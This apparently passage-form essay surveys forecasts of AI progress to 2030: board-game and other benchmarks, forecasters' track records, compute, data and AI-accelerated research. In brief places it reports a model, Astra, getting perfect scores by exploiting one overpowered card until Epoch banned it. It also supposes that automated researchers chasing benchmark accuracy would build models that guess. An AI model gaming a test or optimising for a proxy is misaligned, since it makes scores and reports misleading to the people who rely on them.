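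Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this. Models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, and try to complete up to 21 objectives. A model normally plays ten times and takes notes as it goes. Its score is the better of its last two games.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games. An experienced human player had completed 20 objectives, far more than any of the models.

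The models' main problem was fatigue, which removes cards from a player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and played fewer than 8 rounds, while random play lost 3.5 and lasted about 5. The models also tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble applying good strategies as well as discovering them. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more.

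Since Astra's release in September, the leading models have scored higher on average than the median human participant and have sometimes matched the best one, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Part of the rise came from a single overpowered card. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises one researcher's reports, says that Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting this card, which Epoch AI then banned.

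The ban makes sense because the card lets a player skip most of the fatigue management and route planning that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Epoch AI also checked several other leading models and found that losing the card made no significant difference to their scores. The ban might still look like moving the goalposts, since the best human player had used the same card. Astra's discovery was also a real achievement, because earlier models had the card and never found out how powerful it was.

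Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two, since a high score alone may mean that the model started out better. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3.

So models have begun to learn from practice, but the gains are modest for a game with 21 objectives. Generality Labs argued in its audit that the benchmark's note-taking arrangements hold models back, and Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most they could learn. A few months before October, the leading models could barely win the card game Slay the Spire. They now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest.

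### Failures that remain

Progress has been slowest in physical work. Marcus predicted at the end of 2025 that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". In September 2026, he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use was even 1% as productive as a person (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). Brooks has doubted such robots for years and gave no measurements, but his comment fits LeCun's argument that success in mathematics won't carry over to housework.

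In December 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and leaves out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
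| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that software can check |

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance in early 2025.

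Marcus had predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in 2025, and counted that as correct. In September 2026 Marcus still put the number solved at "approximately zero". That count is strict, but most of the tasks require reliability, which models still lack. Even Claude Fable 5.2 gets 12% of AA-Omniscience's hard factual questions wrong when it can't search, which suggests it can't reliably write obituaries without inventing facts, as one of the tasks requires.

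Two of the tasks look closer to being solved than Marcus's count suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A model that can rewrite a formal proof of that size may also be able to translate human-written proofs into formal ones, though the bet's suggested test is 20 papers from different areas with no failures. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn small unfamiliar games quickly, but the task covers "almost any new video game", including much larger ones.

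Under Marcus and Brundage's terms, a task also counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. That rule helps Brundage, but the list helps Marcus because AI can't reach eight tasks without producing at least one of the Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays or Nobel-level discoveries. Marcus could therefore win even if AI did everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do.

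## What do forecasters expect by 2030, and how good is their record?

Forecasters predicted 2025 benchmark scores fairly well but have mostly been too cautious about 2026. They disagree widely about 2030. Some expect AI to outdo the best human expert in every field by then, while the median expert on one large panel expects a model that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

### The 2025 survey

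AI Digest found its 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and X, so most of them probably followed AI closely already. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Error (points) |
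|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so two rows have two starting scores. The median forecasts were off by 10 points on average. Someone who predicted no change from the higher starting scores would have been off by 30, so the forecasters showed skill.

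Forecasters probably got Cybench wrong for two reasons. Some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and only remarked that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. On OSWorld, the pessimists expected models to struggle with the visual side, but a model can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. The benchmark's makers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the final score is for a somewhat different test.

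The SWE-Bench forecast was ambitious, though this was hard to see beforehand. Together, the many models Epoch AI has run on this benchmark have solved 87% of the problems. A single model would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined to score 88%.

Even the excellent FrontierMath forecast owed some of its accuracy to luck. The median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. Pooling the two groups cancelled much of the error.

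About a third of the forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the four benchmarks above and RE-Bench, 81% of these ranges contained it. That is close to perfect calibration, but it is based on only five outcomes, and for Cybench the figure was 70%. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were much worse. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, actual revenue was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the ranges included it.

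AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that these forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. Forecasters who expected it later than 2030 did just as well on the benchmarks, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who will be right over ten. The results therefore don't show that the world is on track for 2030, even though they would "naively" suggest it. The 2026 edition of the survey closed on 25 January and can't be scored until the year is over. It also covers how much AI speeds up AI research.

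### From release date to rating to score

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, forecast some of the same benchmarks with a statistical model. The method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* starts from a release date and predicts the best model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. Elo ratings come from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

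1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it 64% of the time. The researchers fitted a straight line to ratings over time, then an S-curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. For example, if the best rating starts at 1,300 and rises by 10 points a month, it reaches 1,420 after a year. An S-curve that gives a score of 50% at 1,300 and 73% at 1,360 would then forecast a score of 88% at the end of the year.

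The forecasters chose this method after testing six methods on 38 older models, partly because release dates and ratings are public, while training computation often isn't. They made separate forecasts for models in simple agent software and for models whose developers had worked hard on the tools and prompts. For SWE-Bench Verified in January 2026, these forecasts were 54% and 87% respectively. The record was 80.9%, so the second forecast, which is the comparable one, was 6 points too high. The equivalent forecast for Cybench was 66%, which was 16 points too low.

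The survey's median forecaster made almost exactly the same errors as the statistical model. That suggests both were extrapolating from much the same evidence, and that their agreement shouldn't have made anyone more confident.

For RE-Bench, the researchers expected models to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that level in 2025. The interval contained the date, but it spans almost eight years, so it is of little use for planning. Nearly all the models the forecasts were based on predated reasoning training, so some of the researchers thought their estimates were too conservative. The estimates did turn out too conservative for Cybench and RE-Bench, but not for SWE-Bench.

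### Did the errors run high or low?

The best-known older forecasting error was a large underestimate. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years ahead of the forecast, and models have since saturated the benchmark.

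Cotra came third in the 2025 survey but overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the o3 result came out about a week after Cotra's forecast. Cotra's revenue forecast was too low by almost half. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that these errors are the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

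Cotra's errors for 2026 have mostly been underestimates instead. Cotra started from past trends and forecast a 24-hour time horizon. By March that already looked too low, and Cotra guessed that the true figure would be above 100 hours by December. Cotra also used past trends to forecast that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of the year, which looks about right, since the line Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models reaches roughly 170.

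One possible reason is that very long tasks are easier than their length suggests. Cotra argues that debugging a single fault is hard to divide between people, while a month-long project splits fairly naturally into smaller projects. A model that gets slightly better at day-long tasks might then handle month-long ones too, and its time horizon would rise sharply while its index score rose at the usual pace.

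In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra checked ten more predictions in August. Five covered tasks rated about 80% likely by the end of the year, and five covered harder tasks rated about 20% likely.

| Area | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
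| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

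Cotra concluded that such milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. But Cotra chose tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Planning a wedding is a better test of reliability, because a single mistake, such as forgetting the caterer, can spoil it. Cotra thinks AI would do much worse on a project of that size because of poor reliability and judgement.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes being surprised twice, first by Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, then by Opus 4.6. The overall record doesn't show a constant bias that a forecaster could correct for. Forecasts for 2025 were too high for one well-known benchmark and too low for others, and those for 2026 have mostly been too low for software and mathematics. Forecasts of context windows and hallucination have often been too optimistic. For example,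 the thirty-fold growth in context windows stopped, and hallucination was not fixed within two years as promised.

Technical forecasts have done better than social ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay about 2026 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly expected that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then develop into agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, which turned out much smaller than feared. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that nobody can forecast them by extending a line on a chart.

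### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

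These dates look late. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours from there would take 1.4 doublings, which is about six months at the pace METR has measured since 2023 and about nine months at the slower pace since 2019. Either pace would reach eight hours by early 2027, about three years before the experts' date.

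The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for higher reliability. On METR's curve with b = 1, a model that succeeds on 99% of eight-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of 198 hours. Mythos Preview's figure would have to double six times to reach that, which would happen in mid-2028 at the faster pace and mid-2029 at the slower one. The curve probably doesn't hold at 99%, so this forecast is much less reliable than one for 80% success. Some tasks are faulty or impossible, and a model that fails one task in fifty because it misreads instructions may go on doing so however long its horizon gets.

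The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 20% (80% × 25%).

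Forecasts from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and several guests are far more aggressive. Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about how soon AI will surpass all human experts (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Mowshowitz reports the forecast of Paul Christiano, who thinks developers should pause work on frontier algorithms (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz 2026).

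| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | 10% to 20% chance of the same; full automation around 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
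| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in 2047, if it comes this century |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI in 2050, if it comes this century |

The definitions differ, and the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which were a major reason for Patel's change of mind. Even so, the range is very wide for people looking at the same technology.

These headline forecasts are about tasks and jobs, so their implications for memory and hallucination have to be inferred. AI as good as the best expert in every field would have to keep track of months of work and know when it is unsure, because lawyers and doctors have to do both. So if Patel is right, memory and hallucination problems will be largely solved by 2030 in ordinary use, if not on every test. He doesn't think they are solved yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says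 that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos, and that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities.

Erdil expects full automation only around 2040, but his forecast for 2027 is easier to check. He thinks AI will by then be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game shop. That would require much better learning and memory than models have shown on Epoch AI's card-based board game, and it would be substantial progress towards one of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

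Long-term memory may also matter less than it seems. Cotra suggests that if a project that takes years can be divided into tasks of a week or two, some AI agents could manage it while others did the tasks, and no agent would need to hold the whole project in its context window. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months of work.

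### Computing power and electricity

All the faster forecasts assume that developers will keep getting more out of their models each year. A shortage of chips is the most obvious threat to that assumption. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their share can therefore triple at most, and after that their supply can grow only as fast as the world's.

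In the scaling law with an α of 0.15, fourfold annual growth in training computation removes 19% of the avoidable loss each year, while twofold growth removes only 10%. A shortage of computing power would slow improvement in the base model without stopping it. It would also make long answers more expensive, so reasoning models would be affected by both problems. Context windows would probably be affected most, because a million-token conversation takes up several chips' worth of memory for one user. Hallucination would be affected least, because a model uses hardly any computation to say "I don't know".

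Electricity limits the largest training runs in particular. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that by 2030 the largest single runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt. A company can answer users' questions from many small sites, but spreading one pretraining run over distant sites is much harder. Reinforcement learning is in between, because separate sites can generate the practice attempts. A power shortage would therefore probably slow growth in models' general knowledge more than their progress on problems with checkable answers. That would slow the decline in hallucination, since most of the recent fall in wrong answers came from models knowing more.

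### Data and time

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The stock is at least ten times the 20 to 30 trillion tokens in LeCun's estimate for a large model. Better use of the same text can postpone the limit. Patel and Han studied pretraining data from 2019 onwards, and Patel said the gains came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, not from finding more text.

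A shortage of training text would affect reasoning least, because programs can generate and check new problems. Long-context training would be harder to supply, because people still need a lot of time to write good questions about several long documents. Text containing rare facts has no substitute, so models would have to look those facts up or decline to answer.

Long training runs have a limit of their own. A company that starts early gets more months of training, but on older chips and with older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run that lasts L years and must end on a fixed date is worth

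L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If efficiency triples every year, g is 1.1 and the best length is about 11 months. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that runs longer than 14 to 15 months would not be worthwhile. If progress has since doubled in speed, the limit has halved to about seven months. Faster research makes very long runs less attractive, so companies can't make up for a lack of chips just by training for longer.

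Long training runs also affect reasoning by delaying feedback, an argument Brown makes about tasks that take weeks to complete. They make hallucination slightly worse, because the training data doesn't cover events after developers collected it. They would hardly affect context length, since developers can add long inputs in a short final stage of training.

### AI speeding up AI research

The main reason to expect a faster trend is that AI now does part of the research. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the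 benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

A doubling would imply a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capabilities depend on training computation and on better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and that computation grows no faster than before. For total progress to double, methods must then improve three times as fast. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally,

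rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × computation for experiments)

If the computation for experiments stays the same, a threefold increase needs nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times at first and perhaps ten by now, because easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

Such reports are probably too high. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a survey of Anthropic's staff in April produced an average estimate of 4 times, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. If staff still overestimate by the same factor, a reported 12 times would really be about 5 times.

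Tadepalli (2026) also objects, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy them more computation for experiments, which then causes part of the speed-up. In Tadepalli's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computation 0.45, so tripling the rate of progress takes 7.4 times the labour if computation stays fixed, but only three times the labour if computation triples too. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration then drops below half. This matters for 2030 because the shortage will limit a feedback loop that needs ever more chips, but not one that runs on software alone.

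Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree on this point. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil sees too little evidence that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips and data. The public evidence doesn't clearly favour either view, since METR's central estimate is compatible with both.

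Faster research would probably help reasoning first, because a program can check many of the results. It could also lengthen context windows, because reducing the compute that attention needs is a well-defined engineering problem and an AI agent could test thousands of designs. Customers would still have to want the longer windows.

The effect on hallucination depends on what the automated researchers try to improve. The researcher Cindy Wu objected to Patel's essay, arguing that choosing a good measure is most of the work. Patel replied that anyone can verify pretraining loss, and that improvements in AI tend to show up on many measures at once. But OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 without a matching jump in general capability scores. Automated researchers that pursued benchmark accuracy alone would have the same incentive as human developers to produce models that guess, and would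 produce them sooner.
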